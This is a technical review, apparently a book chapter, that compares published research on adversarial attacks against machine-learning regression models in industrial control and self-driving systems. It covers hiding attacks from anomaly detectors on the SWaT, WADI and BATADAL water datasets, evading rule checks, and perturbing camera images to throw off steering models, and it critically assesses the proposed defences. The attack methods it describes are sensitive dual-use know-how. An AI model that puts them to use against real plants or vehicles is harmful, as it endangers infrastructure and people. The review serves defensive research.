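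A reconstruction detector compresses the current readings and rebuilds them with an autoencoder. After training on normal operation, the autoencoder rebuilds normal combinations of readings well and unfamiliar ones badly. Erba, Taormina and colleagues attacked a detector of this kind in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*. With r̂ᵢ for the rebuilt value of reading rᵢ, the detector computes

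ε = (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − r̂ᵢ)²

and sounds an alarm when the average of ε over recent time steps is too high. The threshold is the value that ε stays below 99.5% of the time in the training data.

Averaging the squared reconstruction error over sensors can help an attacker who needs only one very wrong reading. If the autoencoder reconstructs 42 of 43 readings perfectly, the squared error of the last one can reach 43 times the threshold without triggering an alarm. In practice, a wrong input usually also worsens the reconstruction of related readings, which lowers this limit.

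### The water datasets

SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a small working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design that produces five gallons of drinking water a minute. It has six stages, including ultrafiltration and reverse osmosis, and 51 sensors and actuators. Small industrial computers called controllers read the sensors and operate the actuators, which are mainly pumps and valves, and a supervisory system collects their data. The best-known SWaT dataset covers seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. In some of these attacks, the attacker raises the reading of a level sensor, so the controller keeps pumping water out of a nearly empty tank, which may damage the pump.

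The dataset from WADI, a water distribution testbed at the same university, covers 14 days of normal operation and two days with 15 attacks. BATADAL is a simulated distribution network with 43 variables, recorded every 15 minutes over a year of normal operation and during 14 attacks.

SWaT's readings changed between the two recording periods even without an attack. Zizzo and colleagues found that the water conductivity readings soon left the range covered by the training data, so they dropped the chemical sensors from their detector. A plant's operators would have to retrain a detector as conditions change or accept more false alarms.

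### Hiding recorded attacks from a forecasting detector

Zizzo and colleagues looked for the smallest set of readings an attacker must falsify to hide each recorded SWaT attack for its entire duration. Their attacker carries out the physical attack and separately changes the data the detector receives. The attacker knows the detector and its thresholds, and can predict how the plant will behave during the attack, except for random sensor noise.

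The simpler of the two methods sends the detector's prediction back to it as the next reading. The falsified sensors then have no residual, but the method does nothing to prevent alarms at other sensors. The second method adjusts the false readings over the whole attack until no alarm would sound at any sensor. This is harder than attacking an image classifier because each false reading is both the value that the detector compares with its previous prediction and an input to its later predictions. A step that should reduce the residuals can therefore increase them, so the method has to search for a suitable step size each time.

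The method starts with the sensor that exceeds its threshold the most, adds others only if necessary, and then drops any that are no longer needed. It doesn't test every combination, so a smaller set of sensors might sometimes be enough.

Two pairs of attacks ran back to back, and each pair counts as one attack, which leaves 34. Without concealment, the detector caught 24 of them when it monitored 12 continuous sensors, and 29 when it monitored 26 sensors and actuators. The attacker hid 23 of the 24 by falsifying an average of 2.87 sensors, and 27 of the 29 by falsifying an average of 3.74 signals. The attacker failed to hide the other three because of unpredicted sensor noise.

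With continuous sensors only, 17 of the 23 hidden attacks required falsifying just one or two sensors, while the other six required falsifying five to ten. Attacks that disturb much of the plant are harder to hide. Those that set off alarms at six or more sensors required falsifying 5.63 sensors on average, compared with 1.4 for the rest.

One attack raised a tank's level reading to make the tank run empty, which set off alarms at four continuous sensors. Falsifying only the detector's copy of that reading stopped all four alarms. The false level shifted the forecasts for the other three sensors close enough to their unaltered readings to avoid alarms.

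Zizzo and colleagues also tested the false readings on a second detector with the same architecture and training data but different parameters. Of the 23 hidden attacks, 18 remained hidden. When the detector also monitored actuators, 15 of the 27 hidden attacks remained hidden. Attacks that started from the first detector's own predictions transferred better because they left the residuals further below the thresholds.

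These results come from recorded data and rest on the strong assumption that the attacker can foresee the plant's behaviour. But an attacker who can choose which attack to launch may not need to hide it, since the detector with 12 sensors missed ten of the 34 attacks even when they were not hidden.

### Attackers who control only some readings

Erba and colleagues required their attacks to finish before the next reading is due. Their white-box attacker knows the reconstruction detector and its thresholds, and repeatedly adjusts whichever reading has the largest reconstruction error, keeping it within its normal range. Their black-box attacker knows only that the detector uses deep learning, and never queries it, because a query could raise the alarm. This attacker records normal operation, trains an autoencoder on the recordings, and uses it to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones.

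They compared both attacks with replay, in which the attacker sends readings recorded at the same time on an earlier day. The table shows the detector's recall, the share of attacked time steps that it flags. Lower recall means the attack is better hidden.

| Readings the attacker can change | Dataset | No concealment | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | BATADAL | 0.60 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
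| All | WADI | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Those of one controller | BATADAL | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Those of one controller | WADI | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Replay works very well for an attacker who controls all the readings, because the detector then receives a genuine recording of normal operation. If the attacker controls only some of them, the replayed readings don't match the current values of the rest. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay increases the number of alarms when the attacker controls less than 95% of the readings.

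The success of a replay attack depends on which readings the attacker controls as well as how many, so that figure is not a general limit. On BATADAL, replay raised recall above its original value until the attacker could replay about 40 of the 43 readings, but replaying a single controller's readings worked almost as well as the other two attacks. On WADI, replaying three or more well-chosen readings lowered recall. In Zizzo and colleagues' experiments, replay hid most of the attacks that the detector caught with actuators included, although it needed 10.26 of the 26 signals on average.

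The black-box attack worked with only 5% of the normal recordings, about 16 hours for WADI. With that data, an attacker who could change all readings reduced recall to 0.24. An attacker who could read and change only one controller's data reduced it to 0.45. The attack also transferred to two other detectors trained on BATADAL, one with an LSTM and one with a convolutional network. The LSTM detector was the most vulnerable of the three.

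Erba and colleagues then ran their detector on the WADI testbed and manipulated its actuators in five ways. The detector caught four of the five manipulations when they were not concealed. When either attack was used to conceal them, it caught none. This shows that the false readings can be computed fast enough, but the attacker controlled every reading and the researchers simulated the falsification. The detector had also raised two false alarms in seven hours of normal operation, which would be a nuisance in a working plant.

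A detector with low recall can still expose an attack. A recall of 0.12 means the detector flags 12% of the time steps under attack, and one alarm may be enough for an operator to investigate. Zizzo and colleagues used a stricter standard, counting an attack as hidden only if it raised no alarm.

### Which copy of the readings the attacker changes

In both studies, the detector and the controllers can receive different readings. The attacker can tell a controller that a tank is full, which keeps the pump running, and send the detector a reading that fits the measured flows. If both receive the same reading, a high one keeps the pump running but doesn't fit the outflow, while one that falls with the outflow eventually makes the controller stop the pump.

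Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, studied the harder case, in which the false data must both deceive the detector and achieve the physical attack. According to Zizzo and colleagues, Kravchik and Shabtai found no effective attack, even when the attacker fully knew the detector and the plant's future states. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that no such attack exists. Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that neural networks trained under the constraints of physical laws deserve more trust than other neural networks.

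In *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), Jia, Wang and colleagues also changed the data before it reached the controllers. They didn't examine whether the false data could still break the plant, so their results do not contradict Kravchik and Shabtai's finding.

| Attacker | Knowledge | Data the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| Zizzo and colleagues | Detector, thresholds and future plant behaviour, except sensor noise | The detector's copy |
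| Erba and colleagues, white-box | Detector and thresholds | The supervisory system's copy |
| Erba and colleagues, black-box | Recordings of normal operation | The supervisory system's copy |
| Kravchik and Shabtai | Detector and future plant states | Readings used for both control and detection |
| Jia and colleagues | Forecasting network, plus whether data pass the plant's rule checks | Readings and actuator states sent to the controllers |

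Wang, Ko and colleagues (2023) left white-box attacks out of their survey, *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems*, because they consider such attacks less realistic in working systems. That is a fair point about likely attackers, but Erba and colleagues' black-box results suggest that keeping the detector secret offers only limited protection.

Comparing a plant's supervisory records with its control-level records should expose an attacker who can falsify only one of them. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) includes "split-view" test scenarios based on SWaT, in which the supervisory records look harmless while the control-level records contain the attack values. Authenticating every sensor's signal is a more direct remedy, and Erba and colleagues say it would eventually prevent attacks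 of this kind. However, it would add cost, and many plants have decades-old devices that don't support it.

### Checking readings against physical rules

SWaT has 23 rules that describe how its sensors and actuators should behave together. For example, if the level in the first tank is at or below 500 mm, the inlet valve should be open 12 seconds later. Jia and colleagues tested whether these rules stop attacks on an LSTM detector that adds up residuals in much the same way as Zizzo and colleagues' detector.

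The attack takes one gradient step on the squared prediction error. It lowers the error in records of attacks to hide them, and raises it in normal records to cause false alarms. In its strongest form, it changes sensor readings by up to 10% and also falsifies the reported states of pumps and valves. The rules caught 88.12% of these altered records. One rule about two pumps accounted for 71.28% of the detections, and seven rules caught none.

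The attacker then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best candidates found so far, to search for combinations of actuator states that passed the rules. The attacker needed to know only whether each candidate passed. The detector's accuracy was 89.40% before any attack and 86.11% with the rules in place, but it fell to 39.56% against the adapted attack, which the rules no longer caught.

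Most of that drop comes from false alarms rather than hidden attacks. The detector's recall fell only from 0.86 to 0.76, but just 14% of its alarms were correct. Changing the sensor readings by 1% and leaving the actuators alone hid more attacks, lowering recall to 0.53. Jia and colleagues also recalculated which records count as attacks from the altered readings, so their scores don't show what was really happening in the plant.

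This is one of the few tests of an industrial defence against an attacker who adapts to it. It shows that an attacker can satisfy a fixed list of rules, but not whether they could still empty a tank while doing so.

### Training on altered data

Erba and colleagues argue that adversarial training, a natural defence against these attacks, does not apply to a reconstruction detector. The detector learns only from normal operation, and the defender has no examples of attacks to train on. The data assumed to be normal may also be contaminated. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) examines this separate problem in eleven detectors on SWaT.

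Jia and colleagues instead trained separate classifiers to distinguish altered records from original ones. On SWaT, a neural network and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, were both about 99% accurate or better when tested on the same kind and amount of noise they were trained on. But after training on 10% sensor noise, both did no better than chance on 1% sensor noise. Training on the weakest noise generalised much better, and on WADI the random forest worked almost perfectly for every combination of training and test noise. In these tests, the attacker did not try to deceive the new classifiers.

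Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, report a more optimistic result. They generated 112,480 altered records from the SWaT attack data, added them to normal data, and trained classifiers that reached 95% accuracy on the original attack data. But the training set contained altered versions of records from the test set, so the result is little evidence that the classifiers can detect unfamiliar attacks. About 88% of the test records are normal, so a classifier that never raised an alarm would be about 88% accurate. The test also didn't include new attempts to evade the retrained classifiers.

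In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker by trial and error on a physical testbed that mixes liquids. It learned to introduce small, carefully timed disturbances that wear out equipment and lower product quality. These disturbances reduced the recall of several neural detectors by 17% to 28% in black-box tests and by up to 99.95% in white-box tests. The researchers also trained detectors against this attacker as it kept learning, which is more demanding than training on a fixed set of altered records, and report that this made the detectors more robust. They did not study detectors based on physical rules.

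### Measuring how the residuals are distributed

Even a stealthy attack may change the overall pattern of the residuals. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Kreso, Tarif and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that looks for such changes. The detector runs a digital twin, a linear model learned from normal data, alongside the plant. A Kalman filter combines predictions with new measurements to keep the twin in step with the plant, and produces a residual for each sensor.

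The detector takes the last 60 residual vectors and calculates their mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂, which describes how much they vary and how they vary together. It then measures how far this distribution is from the normal one, with mean zero and covariance Σ, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For p sensors and normally distributed residuals, this is

D = ½ [tr(Σ⁻¹Σ̂) − p + μ̂ᵀΣ⁻¹μ̂ + ln(det Σ / det Σ̂)]

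D is zero when the two distributions are the same. The term with μ̂ grows when the residuals shift in one direction, and the sum of the other terms grows when the covariance of the residuals changes.

Suppose an attack shifts one sensor's residuals by half a standard deviation. With a threshold of 3.09 standard deviations, a single residual then triggers an alarm about 0.5% of the time instead of 0.2%, which an operator would hardly notice. But the shift raises D to roughly 0.13, and in normal operation D exceeds 0.08 only about 1% of the time if the residuals are independent. A cumulative sum can catch a steady shift too, but D also responds when two sensors' errors stop rising together as they normally do.

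On recorded attacks, the detector performed slightly better than TranAD, a transformer-based detector. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.832 against TranAD's 0.825 on SWaT and 0.615 against 0.602 on WADI. In one long SWaT attack, it raised the alarm after 43.5 seconds, compared with 88 for TranAD. It is also about 600 times as fast on an ordinary processor, which may matter more to a plant with old hardware. It still missed about half of the attack records on WADI, where the residuals also deviated slightly from a normal distribution.

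Kreso and colleagues did not test the detector against an attacker who knew about it. The detector should catch the simplest attack by Zizzo and colleagues if enough sensors are involved, because that attack feeds predictions back, which makes the residuals unnaturally small and increases D. An attacker who knew this could add noise that resembles the normal residuals. Results on the recorded attacks don't measure how well the detector would work against such an attacker, because those attacks were not designed to evade it.

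### Changing when messages arrive

An attacker may be able to hide an attack by slightly shifting the timing of its network messages, without falsifying any values, as Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) do in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*. Many detectors summarise traffic in fixed time windows, so moving a message from one window to another changes the summaries of both. The attacker needs no access to the detector and sends it no test queries.

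The attack targeted classifiers of network traffic, not regression models, and worked only on connections with enough messages. A forecasting detector that averages sensor readings over fixed windows could have a similar weakness, since a late reading would change the averages it uses to make predictions.

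## Steering angle predicted from a camera image

A neural network can steer a car by converting each camera image directly into a steering angle. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to ALVINN, a three-layer network that Pomerleau built in the late 1980s. Nvidia revived the approach in 2016 with DAVE-2, a convolutional network. That year Udacity, an online school, held a public competition to predict steering angles from dashboard-camera images, and researchers later used the competition's data and entries to test attacks.

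A steering model's output turns the wheel, so the attacker wants a large error. This differs from the chemical and water plants, where the attacker needed small residuals because the models only determined whether an alarm sounded.

Most of this work dates from 2019 and 2020 and is best read as history. The networks take one image at a time as their only input. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) attacks newer driving systems that combine several cameras with a laser scanner and predict a path for the car to follow.

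### Direction as a class, angle as a number

Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019), in *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, attacked two versions of the same kind of network, a classifier that chooses between left, straight and right and a regression model that predicts the angle. They used 33,608 Udacity images, reduced to 128 × 128 pixels, and divided all steering angles by 25. An angle of more than 0.15 on this scale, or 3.75 degrees, counted as left or right. About 70% of the images counted as straight.

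Both attacks adapt the Carlini-Wagner attack. Against the classifier, it looks for the smallest L2 perturbation that produces a chosen wrong direction. Against the regression model, it minimises

‖δ‖₂ − c · (f(x + δ) − y)²

where y is the recorded angle. The constant c determines how much perturbation the attacker accepts for a larger error, and Chernikova and colleagues found that c = 100 gave the best compromise.

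| | Direction (classifier) | Angle (regression model) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Epoch (a competition entry) and a version of DAVE-2 | Epoch |
| Attacked images | 300, each towards both wrong directions | 100 |
| Result | 100% success | Squared error 2.4 times as large in the median, 69 times at most |
| L2 size of the perturbation | Up to 0.82 on Epoch, 121 on DAVE-2 | 0.05 in the median, below 0.57 for 90% of images |

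An L2 size of 0.82, spread evenly over the image, changes each colour value by about one brightness step out of 255, which is too little to notice. If both networks used the same pixel scale, a size of 121 spread the same way would change each value by more than half the brightness range, so the hardest images for DAVE-2 must have changed visibly.

The predicted angles hardly moved, and the 69-fold increase in error is large mainly because the errors before the attack were so small. The largest squared error among the 100 images rose from 0.002 to 0.014, or from about 1.1 degrees to 3.0 degrees. The model's average squared error was 0.03, a typical error of over 4 degrees, so the attacked images were ones it already predicted unusually well.

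In one example, the attack moved the regression model's prediction from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees. Under the classifier's scheme, this would be a change from left to straight, because the boundary is at −3.75 degrees. The attack on the classifier could also turn left into right, which would require a shift of more than 7.5 degrees in the regression model. The reported errors imply that none of the 100 predictions moved by more than about 4 degrees.

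This doesn't show that the regression model was more robust. The attack on the classifier continued until the label changed, while the attack on the regression model balanced a large error against a small perturbation. A fair comparison would give both attacks the same perturbation budget and count how often the predicted angle crosses the same 3.75-degree threshold.

Chernikova and colleagues assume that an attacker has taken over one of the car's electronic control units. These units communicate over a shared network without authentication, so a compromised one can send false camera images.

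### Five attacks on three networks

In *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) ran a broader comparison on the Udacity data, with 33,805 training images and 5,614 test images. They attacked Epoch, DAVE-2 and VGG16, an image classifier whose last layer they replaced so that it outputs an angle. Angles lie between −1 and 1, and the networks' typical error was about 0.1, half that of a model that always predicts 0. The networks would have ranked sixth to eighth in the competition, behind entries that process video.

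An attack counts as successful if it moves the prediction by more than 0.3, about three times the typical error. Deng and colleagues don't state how many degrees this is. They chose this threshold partly because a path drawn with this deviation clearly leads the wrong way, and partly because the success rates of all five attacks start to fall there. The second reason is somewhat circular, since the attacks are designed to shift the prediction by the threshold.

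All five attacks push the output toward f(x) + Δ, where Δ is the desired shift. Because this target differs from the clean prediction, the gradient isn't zero at the start.

- IT-FGSM repeats the fast gradient sign method, here for five steps.
- Opt uses a standard optimiser for up to 100 steps to reach the target while keeping the perturbation's L2 size small.
- Opt-uni looks for one universal perturbation that works on every image. It starts with a perturbation for one image and adjusts it for each of the others.
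- AdvGAN trains a generator, a network that turns an image into an attacked image. A second network learns to tell attacked images from real ones, which pushes the generator to make its changes look natural.
- AdvGAN-uni trains a generator to produce one universal perturbation.

The table shows the attack success rates when the attacker has white-box access.

| Network | Parameters, millions | IT-FGSM | Opt | AdvGAN | Opt-uni | AdvGAN-uni |
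|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 6.3 | 31.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 96.4% |
| Epoch | 33.6 | 59.2% | 91.2% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| VGG16 | 68.2 | 16.2% | 95.8% | 98.0% | 99.9% | 96.3% |

Epoch predicted a steering angle of −0.04 for one unmodified road image. IT-FGSM moved the prediction to 0.03, Opt to 0.27, AdvGAN to 0.36 and Opt-uni to 0.67. The two AdvGAN attacks added patterns that resembled the lane markings, so their generators had apparently learned which parts of the scene the network relies on.

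Deng and colleagues suggest that more complex networks are harder to attack, and Chernikova and colleagues gave the same explanation for why DAVE-2 needed larger perturbations than Epoch. The evidence is weak because DAVE-2 resisted the weaker attacks better than Epoch in both studies, even though it had many more parameters than Epoch in Chernikova and colleagues' study (467 million) and far fewer in Deng and colleagues'. Size made almost no difference against the four stronger attacks.

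### Unequal perturbation budgets

The gap between IT-FGSM and the other attacks is hard to interpret because the attacks could change pixels by different amounts. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, IT-FGSM had a limit of 0.01 and took five steps, so it could change a pixel by at most 0.05 even if the limit applied to each step separately. AdvGAN could change a pixel by up to 0.3. Opt penalized perturbation size but had no fixed limit, and its 100 steps of about 0.005 could add up to 0.5. Deng and colleagues don't report the actual size of the perturbations.

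Zhang and colleagues tested attacks on simulated driving videos and allowed none of them to change a pixel by more than two brightness steps out of 255. Their own attack, UniAda, finds one perturbation for a whole video and tries to change both steering and speed. On a model called CILRS, it moved the steering angle by 29.2 degrees on average. Three other iterative attacks moved it by 16.6 to 22.6 degrees, and single-step FGSM by only 1.0 degree. A single-step attack is therefore weak even under the same limit, although these results don't show how IT-FGSM would have done in Deng and colleagues' experiments with a larger limit.

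They also report success rates at several thresholds, counting only shifts in the intended direction. UniAda succeeded against CILRS on 96.3% of images at a threshold of 3.5 degrees and on 45.4% at 28 degrees. On MotionTransformer, a more complex model trained on Udacity data, the rates were 33.5% and 5.3%, with the perturbation limited to five brightness steps. That model also uses optical flow, a measure of how the scene moves between frames, which the attack left unchanged. These results are far below the near-perfect rates in Deng and colleagues' table, which come from simpler models and much looser limits on the perturbation.

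The number of steps mattered even more when Nadella, Barua and colleagues (2022) attacked ResNet32, a deeper network, in *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness of Steering Angle Prediction with Attention Mechanism*. The network's typical error without an attack was about 13 degrees. With the same nominal budget of 0.01, FGSM raised it to 27 degrees and PGD to 125 degrees, a far wider gap than in Nguyen and Raff's small networks.

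Nadella and colleagues added attention modules, which help the network give more weight to the relevant parts of the image. This cut the mean squared error under the PGD attack by 46%, which they describe as a gain in robustness. But the typical error was still 92 degrees, so the car would hardly have been safer. It's also doubtful that the limit on how much the attack could change the image worked as intended, because making it 300 times as large raised the mean squared error under PGD only from 4.8 to 5.9.

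### Transfer between the networks

Deng and colleagues then computed perturbations on one network and tested them on the other two. They used only the attacks that can be prepared in advance, because IT-FGSM and Opt need the target network's gradient for each new image. The average success rate fell to about 4%. The table shows the range over the three attacks.

| Computed on | Tried on Epoch | Tried on DAVE-2 | Tried on VGG16 |
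|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | – | 0.1–5.4% | 0.2–0.7% |
| DAVE-2 | 2.5–9.8% | – | 0.4–8.4% |
| VGG16 | 0.6–3.9% | 0.1–30.0% | – |

The 30% comes from Opt-uni, which distorts images more than the other attacks. Deng and colleagues also conclude that perturbations computed on VGG16 transfer best, but this conclusion depends on the 30% result. Without it, the VGG16 perturbations have an average success rate of 1.5%, slightly below the 1.8% for those computed on Epoch.

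Perturbations often transfer between classifiers. A common explanation is that classifiers trained for the same task learn similar decision boundaries. Deng and colleagues suggest that regression models may instead fit the same data with different surfaces, so a perturbation that works on one has little effect on another. They didn't test this hypothesis.

There are simpler explanations for the poor transfer. Their attacks are targeted, because they aim for a particular shift. A large study covered in the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) found that targeted attacks don't transfer between different classifier architectures either. The success threshold of 0.3 also hides partial transfer, such as a shift of 0.2 that a driver would notice. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019) reports that attacks transfer between regression models for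 EEG, so poor transfer can't be a general property of regression.

Similar networks may also share more weaknesses. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), an attack computed on one version of a driving model worked about as well on another version with the same type of image-processing network.

Deng and colleagues recommend keeping the model's details secret. Secrecy would help against an attacker who has to guess the architecture, but the attacker they assume already runs malware inside the car and may well be able to copy the model. They also note that attackers can extract information from deployed networks.

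### Retraining the networks

Deng and colleagues tested adversarial training by adding attacked images to the training data and retraining each network. They made a separate training set for each attack. The table shows the attack success rate before and after retraining on images from the same attack.

| Attack | Epoch | DAVE-2 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT-FGSM | 59.2% → 39.3% | 31.8% → 12.0% | 16.2% → 5.8% |
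| Opt | 91.2% → 90.3% | 99.3% → 90.3% | 95.8% → 100% |
| Opt-uni | 100% → 100% | 99.9% → 100% | 99.9% → 100% |
| AdvGAN | 100% → 99.8% | 99.5% → 99.8% | 98.0% → 99.8% |
| AdvGAN-uni | 99.8% → 99.3% | 96.4% → 89.5% | 96.3% → 91.8% |

Only the weakest attack became much less effective. The extra images may have made the networks a little more stable in general, rather than teaching them to recognise that attack. VGG16 resisted IT-FGSM better after training on AdvGAN images (3.1%) than after training on IT-FGSM images (5.8%). The networks' accuracy on clean images changed little.

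The results are weaker evidence about adversarial training in general than they seem, because the defender computed the training images in advance. The networks learned to handle a fixed set of perturbations, and the attacker then computed new ones against the retrained networks. In the more demanding form of adversarial training, the defender recomputes the perturbations as the network changes.

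Defensive distillation is a defence for classifiers in which a new network learns from the class probabilities of the original one. These contain more information than a bare label, for instance that a picture of a wolf looks a bit like a dog. A regression model doesn't output probabilities, so Deng and colleagues used the values in its last hidden layer instead. If f is the original network, g the new one, and z and z′ are their hidden values, the new network minimises the average of

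λ‖z − z′‖ + ‖f(x) − g(x)‖

so it learns to copy both the predicted angle and the internal values behind it. The constant λ sets the weight of the internal values.

With λ = 0.1, distillation cut the success rate of IT-FGSM on Epoch from about 60% to nearly 10%. It also weakened Opt but had little effect on the other three attacks. Deng and colleagues suggest that distillation smooths the gradients that IT-FGSM and Opt follow, while AdvGAN learns which features of the road matter. That doesn't explain why distillation had little effect on Opt-uni, which uses the same kind of optimisation as Opt. Opt-uni's larger distortions may be the reason.

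### Detecting the attack

An attack that computes a new perturbation for every frame uses the car's processor, and the car could monitor that use. IT-FGSM and Opt increased graphics memory use by about 50% on Epoch and by 10% to 18% on the other networks. Opt also delayed each prediction by 0.1 to 0.24 seconds, which is too long for a camera that takes 20 images a second. AdvGAN added a delay of about 0.005 seconds and increased memory use by at most 4%.

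The universal attacks added practically no computing load, because the malware only has to add a stored pattern to each image. Monitoring the load would therefore work best against IT-FGSM, the least effective attack, and worst against the universal attacks, which almost always succeeded. Deng and colleagues measured the extra load but didn't test how often an alarm based on it would go off without an attack.

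Feature squeezing checks the image for an attack by running the network on both the original and a simplified copy. The detector makes the copy by reducing the number of colour levels or replacing each pixel with the median of a 2 × 2 neighbourhood. This removes some of the fine detail that an attack relies on, so the two predictions should differ more for an attacked image than for a clean one. Like a residual in a plant, the difference triggers an alarm when it exceeds a detection threshold.

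With a threshold of 0.01, the detector caught almost every attack but also flagged 40% of clean images. With 0.05, which Deng and colleagues consider the best setting, it caught 78% of attacks and flagged 5% of clean images. At 20 images a second, that would still mean one false alarm a second on average.

A car could wait for several suspicious images before reacting. If it required at least five out of ten, and errors in different images were independent, it would catch 99% of attacks and raise a false alarm about once every two hours. But consecutive images of a road look alike, so false alarms would probably come in clusters and the real figures would be worse.

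An attacker who knows about feature squeezing can look for a perturbation that shifts both predictions together. Deng and colleagues didn't test this because an earlier attack of this kind took 20 to 30 seconds per image of a handwritten digit, which is too slow for a moving car. This is a fair objection to computing the perturbation on the road, but an attacker can spend days preparing a universal perturbation beforehand. The 78% therefore applies only to attackers who don't account for the defence.

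### Why rotating the image doesn't help

Some defences for classifiers randomly rotate or crop the image before it enters the network. This disrupts a perturbation that depends on the exact position of each pixel, without changing the correct label.

Rotating or cropping a camera image changes the steering angle that the model has to predict. A rotated image shows the road pointing in a different direction, and cropping one side and stretching the rest back to full size moves the car's apparent position in its lane. The network would then predict a different angle. Deng and colleagues ruled out these transformations as a defence because of the large errors they would cause. Feature squeezing can still work because reducing the colours or smoothing over two pixels leaves the lane markings where they are.

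A defender could in principle correct the predicted steering angle for each image rotation, but would need to know exactly how the correct angle changes with the rotation. Averaging the predictions from many rotated copies might cancel some of the errors, but it would also blur the small differences in angle needed to keep a car in its lane.

### Fog as a perturbation

Weather can disturb a steering model even without an attacker. In *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020) trained a network to add fog to sunny road images in a way that misleads a steering model. They require that a person would still steer the same way, rather than limiting the size of the perturbation, which allows much larger changes. Their foggy images differ from the sunny ones by about 55 brightness steps per pixel, compared with about one in Chernikova and colleagues' attack on the Epoch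 classifier.

The network φ is part of a CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two collections of images without matching pairs. One generator adds fog, another removes it, and the training requires that an image survive the round trip nearly unchanged. Machiraju and Balasubramanian add the loss

θ − |N(φ(x)) − N(x)|

which falls as the predicted angle moves further from its original value. They gave it a weight of 0.2, against 0.8 for the CycleGAN's own losses, because a higher weight ruined the images. The constant θ is the smallest deviation they wanted, 0.5 radians or about 30 degrees. In the printed formula it doesn't affect the gradient, so it can't make training stop pushing once the deviation reaches 0.5. This may be why the average deviations were much larger.

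In tests on two steering models, fog generated with the added loss moved AutoPilot's prediction by an average of 1.09 radians (62 degrees) compared with fog from an ordinary CycleGAN, and Comma AI's by 0.76 radians. Both kinds of fog differed from the sunny images by about the same amount, so poor visibility alone doesn't explain most of the effect.

On average, 48% of the ten participants found the fog in the images realistic when compared with photographs of real fog around Zurich. This figure is rough because there were so few participants, and it doesn't show whether the misleading images were also the unrealistic ones. The study also didn't ask participants how they would steer, although the method assumes that the fog wouldn't change their answer. In thick fog, a driver may be unable to see a bend that was visible in the sunny image.

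Retraining on foggy images reduced the average deviation from 1.81 to 0.17 radians for AutoPilot and from 1.88 to 0.20 radians for Comma AI. This is much better than the result Deng and colleagues got from adversarial training, but the test was easier because the same method generated the fog in the training and test images. Machiraju and Balasubramanian don't report training a new fog generator against the retrained models. The retrained models would probably handle ordinary fog better, which is useful even without an attacker.

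### From a single image to a moving car

All these studies compare predictions on recorded or generated images, so a wrong angle never affects the next image. In a closed loop, where it does, the duration of an error matters as much as its size. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and an attack turns its front wheels one degree too far. In one 0.05-second frame, the car moves about 3 millimetres sideways, which the model can correct in the next frame. If the error lasts for a second, the car moves 1.3 metres sideways and probably leaves its lane.

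A success rate for single images doesn't distinguish between these cases. Sahu and colleagues criticise Deng and colleagues' success threshold because it doesn't depend on whether the deviation leads to a traffic violation. A universal perturbation is probably the more dangerous kind in a closed loop, since it can push the car in the same direction in every frame.

The average error on recorded images is also a poor guide to how well a model drives. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) compares two models with similar prediction errors. One drove successfully, and the other crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) finds no significant correlation between average error and driving performance in newer systems.

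The car's other software can also override a wrong prediction. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), attacks changed the direction predicted by two driving models, but rules elsewhere in the software kept the vehicle in its lane. Tests of the 2019 and 2020 steering models included no such rules.

Another weak point in these scenarios is the access they assume the attacker has. Deng and colleagues assume that the attacker installs malware through a software update and alters the images before the network receives them. Someone with that much control might be able to send false steering commands directly. They argue that the car or its driver could detect direct interference, while a slightly altered image looks normal on the car's display. This argument is plausible for an attacker who wants a crash to look like the model's mistake, but less so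 for one who only wants to cause a crash.

An attacker who can't get into the car's computers can alter the road instead. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) uses marks that resemble skid marks to make simulated cars crash, and *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) uses a patch on the road to attack a lane-centring system.

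## Lane centring and following distance in a driver-assistance system

openpilot is driver-assistance software from the company comma.ai. It runs on a camera device that owners mount in an ordinary car, and it steers along the lane and keeps a distance from the car ahead. The driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Researchers can inspect every step between the camera image and the brakes because the code is public. People also drive with it on real roads. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, put its use at more than 10,000 active users and over 100 million miles.

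The steering networks in the previous section turn an image directly into a steering angle. The network in openpilot instead predicts the shape of the lane and the position of the car ahead, and separate software uses these predictions to steer and brake. A wrong prediction therefore causes a crash only if the controller, the car's mechanics, the safety systems and the driver all fail to correct it in time.

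### From the image to the steering wheel and the brakes

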